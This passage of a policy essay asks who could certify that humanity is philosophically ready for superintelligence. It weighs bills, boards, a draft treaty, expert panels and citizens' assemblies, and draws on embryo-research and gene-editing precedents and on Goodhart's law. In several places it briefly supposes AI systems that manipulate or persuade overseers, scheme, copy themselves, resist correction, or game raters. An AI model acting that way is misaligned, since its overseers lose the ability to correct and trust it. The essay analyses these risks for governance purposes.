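The bill might even ban AI that could help with the philosophy. The sponsors' summary counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while the press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* says it must exceed human performance in most domains. If matching is enough, the bill would ban an AI that equaled the best human philosophers and was about as good at other work. It would also ban "precursor" traits, which according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include a system's ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill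 would ban.

A board of "experts on artificial intelligence" would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice". A philosopher who works on AI might qualify, but the summary mentions no seat reserved for philosophers. In the press release, Sanders promises rules from "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country".

Critics have questioned both the bill's permanence and the department. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country. *Bern notice*, a column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, questions whether Washington is competent to oversee technology that even its developers struggle to understand,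 and warns that politics would influence the department's decisions.

The worry about politics is more serious for certification. A cabinet department is independent of AI companies but not of the president, who can dismiss its head. The week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A secretary serving a president with that view would find it hard to rule that the country had to wait for philosophers.

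#### What the US government already reviews

The US government already sees some models before the public does. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. So the government can enforce a negative verdict without a new law.

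It is less clear what the reviewers look for. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the process works. When the Commerce Department reorganized its AI testing center in 2025, it told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Bills in Congress have a similar focus. A 2025 Senate bill, available on Congress.wiki, would set up a testing program to report on whether AI systems could be used as weapons, copy themselves or scheme. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a program in the Energy Department to collect data on incidents such as loss of control.

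None of these public descriptions mentions anything philosophical. A model could pass every such test and still reason badly about which beings can suffer, or about what it should do when it meets a copy of itself. Secrecy is another problem. Reviewers may have good reasons not to publish instructions for making weapons, but a verdict on philosophy would have little legitimacy if nobody outside the government could read the arguments for it.

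### A board of technical experts

The government could also build the most advanced AI itself and appoint a board to restrain the project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a board of civilian experts whose decisions an act of Congress would make binding. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas.) Before starting to train a large model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the technical staff would have to convince the board that the step was safe. Reversible decisions would need a simple majority, but riskier ones that might be irreversible would need a supermajority. If the staff couldn't convince the board, the project would stop there.

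The Manhattan Project shows why the board's decisions should be binding. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the committee considering how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with the panel's conclusion and could only send petitions. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to model appointments on those of the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, no party can hold more than three of the five seats, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

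Such a list would be harder to write for AI, because people disagree about who is an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She therefore recommends choosing people who know about those risks, and suggests looking in independent organizations such as Redwood Research. Cooper and Oesterheld work on philosophical arguments there, so a board chosen this way might happen to include someone who knows the philosophical problems.

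Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to limit the board to questions of technical safety as far as possible, so that it doesn't gain too much power. But the board would have to decide how much risk to accept. US nuclear regulators require a reactor design to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a large core meltdown. If engineers told the board that a new model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, whether that was acceptable would depend on how much the lives of future people matter and what benefits could justify the risk. The board couldn't use expertise in machine learning to answer either question. Hastings-Woodhouse herself separates estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it, because the decision involves value judgments.

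The board would also be part of the government that was building the AI. Appointing members from both parties would protect the board from one president's wishes, but not from a belief shared by both parties that the country had to build superintelligence before China did.

### An international body

An agreement between rival countries could reduce this pressure. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They describe it as one way to put the October Statement into practice. The treaty would prohibit training any AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese company DeepSeek used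 for its R1 model. Inspectors would track AI chips around the world. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. No other proposal discussed here could enforce a "no" as strongly, but Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt it.

A council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. The halt would continue by default, and both countries would have to agree to any change, including letting anyone legally build superintelligence. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips, and other countries could still attack any attempt to build superintelligence there.

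The treaty has unlimited duration, and its articles on revision and duration contain no test for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions separately:

- researchers have a record, over years, of solving alignment problems
- there is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
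- a single, globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. But none of the suggested conditions concerns what a superintelligence should value or how it should reason. If all of them were met, engineers could reliably make an AI pursue its intended goal, but there might still be no agreed decision theory for two copies of that AI to follow. The council's technical body would have divisions for chips, research controls, intelligence, technical reviews and law, among others, but none for ethics or philosophy.

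The two governments would be only partly independent, because both have leading AI companies on their territory and each would like to be ahead. Their rivalry helps as long as one of them wants to wait, since either can block a change. If both wanted to build, nobody on the council would object. They might also end the halt out of fear. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may someday have to weigh the danger of a secret foreign project against the danger of building superintelligence themselves.

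Legitimacy is a further weakness. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because it can act quickly and reflects which countries matter most in AI. These are good reasons to keep an arms control body small, but they give someone in Nigeria or Brazil little reason to accept the council's view of what is valuable.

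### A developer's own board

A company's board can learn more about its systems than any outsider can, and it can order a halt the same day. It could also let ordinary employees order one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any technical worker on a national project be able to stop a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Keeping the run stopped would require increasingly senior approval. This rule reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most worried person decides instead of the most optimistic. It could work for philosophy too, for example if an employee noticed that a model was persuading its overseers to change the project's aims.

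The board's independence is the obvious problem, since a halt would cost the company money and might put its rivals ahead. Casar told reporters that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind seem to agree, since both publicly supported the bill.

A company's board may not have much power over the company either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who fired him had lost their seats. The dispute was not about philosophy, but directors who halted a project because of an unsolved problem in decision theory could expect at least as much resistance.

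### A panel of philosophers

Philosophers have no reserved seat on the governing bodies in any of these proposals, although the verdict would be about their subject. The case for giving them one is that readiness partly depends on the state of knowledge. Whether an argument has an unanswered objection, for example, doesn't depend on what most people want. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have advantages as moral experts because they are trained to spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can think about moral questions full-time. Governments already let judges and central bankers make decisions that most voters could not make well.

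The democratic objection is that being right doesn't give anyone the authority to decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund says that thinking otherwise is like assuming an expert must be the boss. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows best. A panel that declared humanity ready would expose billions of people to a risk, and one that refused might deny them a cure for a fatal disease. People may reasonably want a say in that decision, especially since they can't check the panel's judgment the way they can check a surgeon's record. The panel would also be unrepresentative if it resembled the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed, most of whom belonged to one tradition.

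Defenders of the panel could reply that citizens already have a way to control experts, because an elected legislature could create the panel, set its criterion and abolish it. The legislature could also limit the panel to reporting which questions are still open and how badly an AI could go wrong on each. Philosophers are better suited to this than to deciding how much risk is acceptable, because they are well placed to show that a supposedly solved problem isn't solved, but their training gives them no special right to risk other people's lives.

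Advice from a body without binding powers would be easy to ignore. Sabah's *Türkiye'den yapay zeka hamlesi! Başkan Erdoğan liderliğinde gerçekleşecek* describes a National AI Ethics Board that Turkey plans to create, with members from government, business, universities and civil society. The board would publish guidance, make ethical assessments and pass on complaints, while other regulators would keep all the binding powers. Many past ethics commissions were also only advisory.

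#### How a panel can contradict its own members

A panel with real power would need rules for combining its members' opinions, and these rules could determine the verdict. Suppose the panel has three members, and readiness requires that people understand both decision theory and consciousness well enough to avoid locking in a grave error about either.

| | P: decision theory | Q: consciousness | Is humanity ready? |
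|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member is consistent, the majority votes contradict each other. Most members accept P and most accept Q, but most deny that humanity is ready, even though being ready just means that P and Q are both true. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same paradox in courts with several judges.

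Whoever writes the panel's rules has to choose how it votes. If the members vote on P and Q separately and the panel draws the conclusion, it will declare humanity ready although two of the three members think otherwise. If they vote directly on readiness, the panel will say no, but no reason for that answer will have majority support. A government that asked which problem still needed work would be told that most of the panel considered decision theory ready and most considered consciousness ready.

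The two rules also lead to different mistakes. Suppose that each member has a 70% chance of judging each question correctly, independently of everything else. A majority of the three then judges a question correctly with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. If people understand decision theory but not consciousness, a panel that votes on each question has about a 0.78 × 0.22, or 17%, chance of wrongly declaring readiness. In a direct vote, each member has a 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, chance of wrongly voting for readiness, and the chance that at least two do so is about 11%. But if people understand both subjects, the panel correctly declares readiness about 61% of the time when it votes on each question, and only about 49% of the time when it votes directly.

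The contradiction can become extreme with more questions. Ten members might consider ten questions, each believing that exactly one is still open, but a different one for each member. Nine of the ten votes on every question would then be that it is settled. A panel that voted on each question would therefore declare humanity ready, although no member believed it was.

The rules could require larger majorities, but these soon become unrealistic. Each of the ten questions would need more than 95% support to guarantee that most members think humanity is ready. With any less, the dissenters on different questions could add up to half the panel. Philosophers are far from that level of agreement on most big questions. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always give complete and consistent verdicts if it allows members to hold any consistent set of opinions, gives them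 equal weight and treats every question in the same way.

The direct vote is the better choice for superintelligence because a mistaken yes could be permanent, while a mistaken no could be corrected later. The panel could require a supermajority on that vote, as Hastings-Woodhouse does for irreversible decisions, and publish each member's answers to the separate questions. In the example, everyone could then see that B wanted more work on consciousness and C wanted more on decision theory.

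### A citizens' assembly

The public could judge how much risk to accept. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen at random hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland used one to consider abortion, which had divided the country for decades. Its 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, recommended a much more liberal law. In 2018, about 66% of voters then approved removing the constitutional ban.

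An assembly on superintelligence would have more legitimacy than a panel of professors, and companies would find it hard to influence the members before anyone knew who they were. It would also measure "public buy-in" better than a poll, because its members would have heard the objections.

A citizens' assembly would be less competent, however. The Irish members could draw on their own experience of pregnancy and family life, but few people have any experience that bears on whether two copies of an AI should cooperate. The members would depend on the experts who briefed them, so whoever chose those experts would have a lot of influence. If half the experts favored causal decision theory and half favored evidential decision theory, the members would have little basis for choosing. They could still decide whether to accept the risk of going ahead while the experts disagreed, since that wouldn't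 require them to know which theory was right.

A national assembly also could not speak for the rest of the world. A global assembly of 100 members, allocated by population, would have about 18 from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. It would represent humanity much better than a council of two governments, but it could not stop anyone from building superintelligence unless those governments chose to obey it. Ireland's assembly, too, only recommended the change, which parliament and the voters then made.

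### AI systems

If AIs become better philosophers than humans, they might be the most competent judges of whether philosophy is ready. They could examine more arguments than any panel, and they would not tire or worry about their careers. But the companies that want approval would probably have trained them. Even an AI from a rival company might make the same mistakes, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

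Scher and colleagues' argument against relying on AIs to solve alignment also applies here. An early AI may not be capable enough to solve the hard problems. A more capable one would have a better chance, but creating it is more dangerous, and people would need good reason to think that it was trying to help, or that they could get useful work out of it even if it wasn't. This is harder in philosophy, because people can test some alignment methods by experiment but may have only the AI's arguments to go on when judging whether its philosophy is sound.

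Humans could keep the final decision and use AIs only as advisers. Hastings-Woodhouse would bar the person who carries out emergency halts from interacting with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. That precaution is practical for someone whose job is to stop a training run on request, but not for a human certifier of philosophy, who would have to read an AI's arguments to judge them.

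AIs would need human permission to give the verdict with any legitimacy, and a public that doubts a panel of philosophers may well doubt a machine more. The AIs would also need humans to enforce a verdict of "not ready". An AI that could, without human help, stop everyone on Earth from building superintelligence would probably be a superintelligence itself, so someone would have had to certify that humanity was ready before that AI was built.

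## How ethics commissions have ruled on unresolved questions

Public bodies have already ruled on questions that philosophers had not settled, as a readiness panel would have to. In the 1980s a British committee had to decide what scientists could do with human embryos, although people disagreed about when a person begins to exist. The main limit it set has been British law for 36 years. In 2015 an international summit set conditions for editing genes that children inherit. The most demanding condition was missing from the next major report, 14 months later.

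### The Warnock Committee

In July 1978 a woman in England gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. IVF often leaves spare embryos, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1982 the British government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 16 members included doctors, social workers, lawyers, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren. The committee published its conclusions in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

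Some people who gave evidence believed that an embryo had the same right to life as a child, which would rule out the research. Others thought an embryo was only a collection of cells and needed no protection. Supporters of the research more commonly thought that embryos deserved some respect, but that the benefits could outweigh it.

The committee declined to say when a person begins. Members thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgments, even though the question looks factual. They asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. They agreed that embryos should have a special status and some legal protection, and most of them thought research could continue under license. They accepted that nobody can prove matters of ultimate value, but they had learned from the evidence that people generally wanted some limits, even if they disagreed about where to put them.

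#### Why 14 days

The committee could not derive a limit from biology, because an embryo develops continuously and every stage depends on the one before. It still wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and it had several proposals to choose from.

| Proposed limit (days after fertilization) | Reason | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | The embryo would begin to implant in the uterus | Some groups that gave evidence |
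| About 11 to 13 | Implantation would be complete | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | None given in the committee's report | British Medical Association |
| 17 | The nervous system starts to develop | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22 to 23, perhaps less a few days for safety | The embryo could not yet feel pain | People who weighed only benefits and harms |

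The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a ridge of cells, appears on about the fifteenth day. Two streaks sometimes form, and this is the last point at which an embryo can become identical twins. The committee therefore treated the streak as the start of an individual's development and set the limit just before it. It recommended that keeping a research embryo alive past the limit be a crime.

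A critic writing in the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* finds twinning an odd basis for the rule, since no research embryo will ever become an individual. The critic adds that many people wrongly believe the limit marks the first appearance of a nervous system. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Warnock admitted that the number was arbitrary but defended it because "everyone can count up to 14". A limit of 13 days would have worked almost as well, since Warnock needed a number that would let a scientist, an inspector and a judge agree on whether someone had broken the law.

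Not all 16 members supported the result. Three opposed any research that used embryos. Four others accepted research on spare embryos but thought it wrong to create embryos for research. The other nine favored allowing research on any IVF embryo, whatever its origin.

#### From recommendation to law

Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but it ran out of time. Medical bodies ran a voluntary licensing scheme in the meantime. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, which set the limit at 14 days or the first sign of the primitive streak, whichever came first. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license the research.

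Many other countries that allow embryo research have adopted the same limit. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the idea to a 1979 US government report, although Congress never made the limit law.

For decades the rule barely limited scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for 14 days anyway. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, wrote in June 2026 that scientists now destroy embryos on the fourteenth day because the law requires it. Many scientists want more time to study miscarriage and congenital disorders. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended a limit of 28 days, as Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports. The HFEA recommended the same limit for Britain in 2024, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator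 recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, calls the fourteen-day rule a notable success because it was clear and stable and won public trust, and urges care in changing it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the rule with help from a citizens' summit of more than 100 people, and planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026. In early December, the Council was still asking on its *Public dialogue* page whether it was time to revisit the rule.

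When the review began, the Council's director, Danielle Hamm, said that the basic ethical considerations might be largely the same as when the Act was passed, but that the science and social norms had changed. So if Parliament extends the limit, it probably won't be because philosophers have found out when a person begins.

Countries are also still divided on whether scientists may create embryos for research, the question that split Warnock's committee nine to seven. On November 10, 2026, the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to allow it, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports. The law keeps the 14-day limit, so senators who disagreed about creating embryos could still point to a familiar boundary. It also forbids implanting the embryos or making genetic changes that children could inherit.

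### Heritable genome editing

Scientists can edit DNA in a patient's body, and the changes end with that patient. If they edit an egg, a sperm or an embryo, the resulting child may pass the changes on. This heritable, or germline, editing became a practical prospect in the 2010s with CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool.

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organizers concluded, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until scientists had resolved the issues of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They had good reason to be strict, because a genetic change would be difficult to remove once it had entered the population,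 and it would not stay in one country.

They did not define consensus, say which society they meant, or name anyone to decide when consensus existed. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence leaves the same points unspecified.

#### How the condition disappeared

The US National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (February 2017) addresses the same question and concludes that clinical trials should be allowed if they meet ten criteria, such as a serious disease, no reasonable alternative and long-term follow-up. None of the ten requires consensus. The closest requires continued reassessment of the benefits and risks with broad public participation. The report's committee conceded that terms such as "serious disease" were "necessarily vague" and expected different societies to interpret them differently.

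The philosopher Françoise Baylis, who had helped organize the 2015 summit, objected in *Human germline genome editing* (2017) that the academies had dropped the consensus condition "with nary a word". She granted that nobody had worked out what the condition meant, but saw this as an opportunity for debate. She also doubted that most people would accept the report's main reason for going ahead, which was that some couples at risk of passing on a disease want healthy children genetically related to both of them.

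Alta Charo, who co-chaired the committee on human genome editing, said in KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) that editing heritable genes was "not ready now" but might become safe enough to try. She described a change from "unthinkable" to "maybe, but only if" in *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible Under Certain Conditions*. Marcy Darnovsky, who runs a group critical of the technology, called the committee's report a "green light" in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*.

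The committee's approach can be defended. A worldwide consensus might never come, and requiring one would give people with no risk of a disease a veto over families who have it. Strict criteria can also win support from people who disagree about ethics. The committee expected some people to accept its criteria because they valued the benefits, and others because they thought the criteria would prevent the harms they feared. It added that opponents might even find the criteria strict enough to prevent every trial. But a government can defend this change openly, and Baylis complained that the committee had not.

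In July 2018 the Nuffield Council concluded that editing embryos could be acceptable in some circumstances (Williams, *Bioethics Council*). It did not ask Parliament to lift Britain's ban immediately.

#### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the public learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. He Jiankui had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried.

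According to Futurism, He Jiankui justified his work with his own ethical guidelines, which he had published in The CRISPR Journal at about the time the news broke. Among other things, they called for respect for the autonomy of edited children. The journal later retracted the article because he had not disclosed his conflicts of interest. According to a BMJ blog post, he was an owner or major shareholder of at least seven gene companies.

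The twins' case failed several of the 2017 report's criteria, so it would be too simple to blame the report for He Jiankui's experiment. Clinics already had ways for a man with HIV to father a child without infecting anyone, and the edited gene does not cause a disease.

The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), from the Hong Kong summit, condemned the experiment as irresponsible, citing weak medical grounds, poor design and secrecy. It said that it was too early for any clinical trials, but that it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps from the laboratory to such trials. Its criteria for the future included "attention to societal effects" but not consensus.

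In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. A group of Chinese bioethicists complained in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists* (2020) that the court had published no explanation, and that the legal basis was unclear because the reported offenses were breaches of administrative rules and ethical norms.

#### After the experiment

In a March 2019 article in *Nature*, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Baylis, called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. They still required consensus, but only within each country, and left national authorities to judge whether their people had reached it. This at least specified who would certify consensus, though a government that wanted to allow heritable editing would have an interest in finding that consensus existed.

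For the academies' next report, an international commission had to describe how to move toward clinical use "should society conclude" that such use is acceptable, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Setting Aside Social Concerns and Public Participation, Scientific Committee Maps a Pathway*. The commission could therefore assume society's approval and work on the technical questions instead. Its main recommendation, in the *Heritable Human Genome Editing Report Summary* (2020), is that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo "unless and until" scientists can reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. The organizers of the 2015 summit had used the same three words to introduce their consensus condition. The commission also wanted countries to hold extensive public discussions before deciding and, according to the National Academies and the Royal Society's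 *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), to put national and international oversight in place first.

| Year | Source of the recommendation | What it asked of society |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Organizers of the Washington summit | Broad consensus on each proposed use |
| 2017 | Committee of the US academies | Continuing public participation |
| 2018 | Organizers of the Hong Kong summit | Attention to societal effects |
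| 2019 | Authors of the call in Nature | Broad consensus within each country |
| 2020 | International commission | Discussion before a country decides |

The dispute continues. In May 2025, several international societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, American start-ups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans for research on editing embryos and said they would establish safety before attempting any pregnancy. He Jiankui finished his sentence in 2022 and, according to a later BMJ post, has said reproductive editing should be allowed in Africa first. Companies and scientists who find one country's rules too strict can look for a country with looser ones.

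### The US National Commission

The US Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in 1974, after the public learned of a study in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Its 11 members wrote recommendations on research involving fetuses, children, prisoners and psychiatric patients. The ethicist Albert Jonsen was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for the commission. In their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, they recall that members with very different religious and professional backgrounds usually agreed on what to do in particular kinds of cases, but appealed to different principles when they explained why.

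Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain about cases than about the theories meant to justify their judgments. Their account is limited as evidence because it comes from two participants who were defending case-based ethics, and the commission's members were all Americans who shared many assumptions about medicine. The members also agreed on the broad principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, which they published in the Belmont Report.

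This kind of agreement could help answer some questions about AI. People with incompatible moral theories could agree that an AI must not deceive the doctors who rely on it. But the method starts from cases that most people judge the same way, and decision theorists disagree about the right choice in the case of the two copies. A superintelligence might face many cases of that kind.

One of the commission's recommendations also shows how much a default rule matters. It called for a permanent ethics board to review federally funded research on IVF embryos, and the government made the board's approval mandatory. Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research* reports that the board endorsed such research in principle in 1979, but its charter expired before it had approved a single project. Nobody appointed a new board, and the requirement for its approval stayed in force until 1993. Kheriaty opposes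 the research, but the episode should worry people on either side, because federal funding was blocked for over a decade by the lack of a certifier whose only general verdict had been favorable.

### An argument from these cases

Someone who has given up on certifying philosophical readiness could draw a hopeful conclusion from this history:

1. A commission can settle a rule without settling the philosophy behind it.
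2. A bright line, meaning a limit so clear that anyone can tell when someone has crossed it, lasts longer than a consensus condition.
3. Neither works unless someone enforces it.
4. So governments should control superintelligence with an enforced bright line, and nobody needs to certify that philosophy is ready.

Warnock's committee and the National Commission are good evidence that people can agree on a rule while the philosophical question stays open. But such a rule is not neutral. Anyone who believes that a person exists from fertilization will think the 14-day rule lets scientists kill people in their first two weeks. The three members of Warnock's committee who opposed all embryo research were outvoted, and the rule was not a compromise with their view. The committee never claimed to have settled the underlying question, so it offers a model for setting limits but not for declaring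 that humanity knows enough.

The evidence that bright lines last longer is weaker than it looks. The 14-day rule had a statute, a regulator and criminal penalties behind it, while the 2015 condition appeared in a statement by summit organizers who had no power to enforce it. The rule also prevented almost nothing until about 2016, when scientists became able to break it. Within ten years, the regulator was recommending that Parliament double the limit.

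Regardless of these differences, a clear limit makes it easier to tell when a rule has been broken or relaxed. Laboratory records can show that someone kept an embryo for a fifteenth day, and Parliament has to vote in public to relax the 14-day rule. The academies could abandon the consensus condition without breaking a rule because nobody had specified what would count as consensus.

However, a bright line can miss cases that its wording doesn't cover. Scientists can now grow models of embryos from stem cells. The Nuffield Council notes that these fall outside the existing British rules, although later versions might develop features such as the capacity to feel pain. In Australia, a decision to treat the models as embryos has effectively stopped the research. The treaty drafted at MIRI limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, so it would miss dangerous systems if developers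 learned to build them with fewer operations.

Enforcement probably explains more than the wording does. Chinese guidelines had clearly prohibited scientists from implanting research embryos since 2003, but He Jiankui implanted them anyway. In the United States, Congress has blocked heritable editing trials with a clause in spending laws that bars the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing them. The clause does not mention philosophy or consensus, but no company can legally run a trial while it is in force.

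### Error and correction

Mistakes in the rules on embryos and genes can be corrected. Parliament can change the 14-day limit if it decides the limit is too long or too short. People who regard embryos as persons would say that the harm already done is irreversible, but the practice that caused it can still be stopped.

Heritable editing is a closer parallel to superintelligence, because descendants may inherit a mistake. Even so, a single mistake would spread slowly. If an edited person carries one altered copy of a gene and has two children, each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so on average one will. If each later carrier also has two children, the expected number of carriers stays at one per generation, even after ten generations, or about 250 years. Doctors would have time to notice a problem and perhaps to treat it. Editing millions of embryos would be far more dangerous, but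 it would take years and be hard to hide.

A superintelligence with mistaken values could copy itself in minutes and resist correction. The Chinese court punished He Jiankui about a year after the public learned of the twins, which was soon enough to deter others. No court could do the same after a superintelligence had taken control, so enforcement would have to prevent the first violation in every country. Warnock's committee could recommend rules for Britain alone because research in other countries did not endanger anyone in Britain.

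It would also be harder to know where to draw the line for AI. Embryologists could tell the committee which structures appear on which day, so the committee could put its limit just before the one it cared about. Nobody has a comparable timetable for AI systems, and developers may not recognize that a system has become impossible to correct until after it has happened. This is a reason to set the limit well before the suspected danger rather than to have no limit, because people could still correct a limit that stopped developers too early. Some of the committee's witnesses wanted a similar margin for pain, with the limit set well before an embryo might feel it.

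Moving the line far enough to allow superintelligence would be a harder problem. Warnock's committee could leave open the question of when a person begins because an embryo in a dish does nothing that depends on the answer. A superintelligence would act on some view of which beings matter, and two copies of it in a prisoner's dilemma would have to cooperate or defect. If a commission let developers build it while those questions were open, the answers would come from the developers or the training process.

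## How a readiness measure would be gamed

The 14-day rule depends on an embryo's age, which laboratory records can establish. A commission on philosophical readiness would have no equally reliable measure, so it would have to rely on scores, votes or lists of solved problems. Companies waiting for permission to build superintelligence would benefit from favorable results.

Goodhart's law originated in 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes four mechanisms behind the law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished the year before. All four could make a measure of readiness unreliable, but only the adversarial one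 requires anyone to cheat.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score reflects error as well as merit. Suppose an AI's score on a philosophy test is its true competence plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If an AI scores 4 points above average, competence and error are expected to contribute equally, so its expected competence is only 2 points above average. A certifier who approved the highest scorer would partly be rewarding luck.

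*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a certifier can use Bayes's rule to discount high scores. In the example, a certifier who needed a competence of 2 would demand a score of 4. To do this, the certifier has to know how large the errors are. Comparing raters reveals the errors that differ between them, but not a mistake they all make.

Discounting can also fail if huge errors are more common than huge differences in competence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the highest scores can then correspond to lower merit. Suppose 1,000 AIs have an average competence of 0 points, with a standard deviation of 1. The test is exact for 99% of them, but the other 1% write in a style that raters love, which adds 10 points to their scores. These ten or so AIs get the top scores, around 10, though their average competence is about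 0. An AI that scored 3 would be a far better philosopher than one that scored 10, because its score would reflect its competence and not its style.

Extremal Goodhart happens when people use a measure outside the range where they tested it. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, worked well for years as AI models' scores rose from GPT-3's 43.9% to GPT-4.1's 90.2%. But about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, and the newsletter Understanding AI points out that a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, so 98% would be a worse sign than 92%. Counting answered objections could fail in the same way as a measure of progress in philosophy. Human philosophers who have answered many objections to a view have usually thought hard about it, but an AI might answer 10,000 in an afternoon, and the count would then show little more than its writing speed.

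Causal Goodhart means treating a symptom as a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of chatbot answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a system trained to recognize good answers may learn to score them by length. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The standard textbooks of a mature science usually all present the same theory. If a government made every university teach decision theory from one textbook, the subject would have this symptom of maturity, but nobody would know any more about what the two copies of an AI should do.

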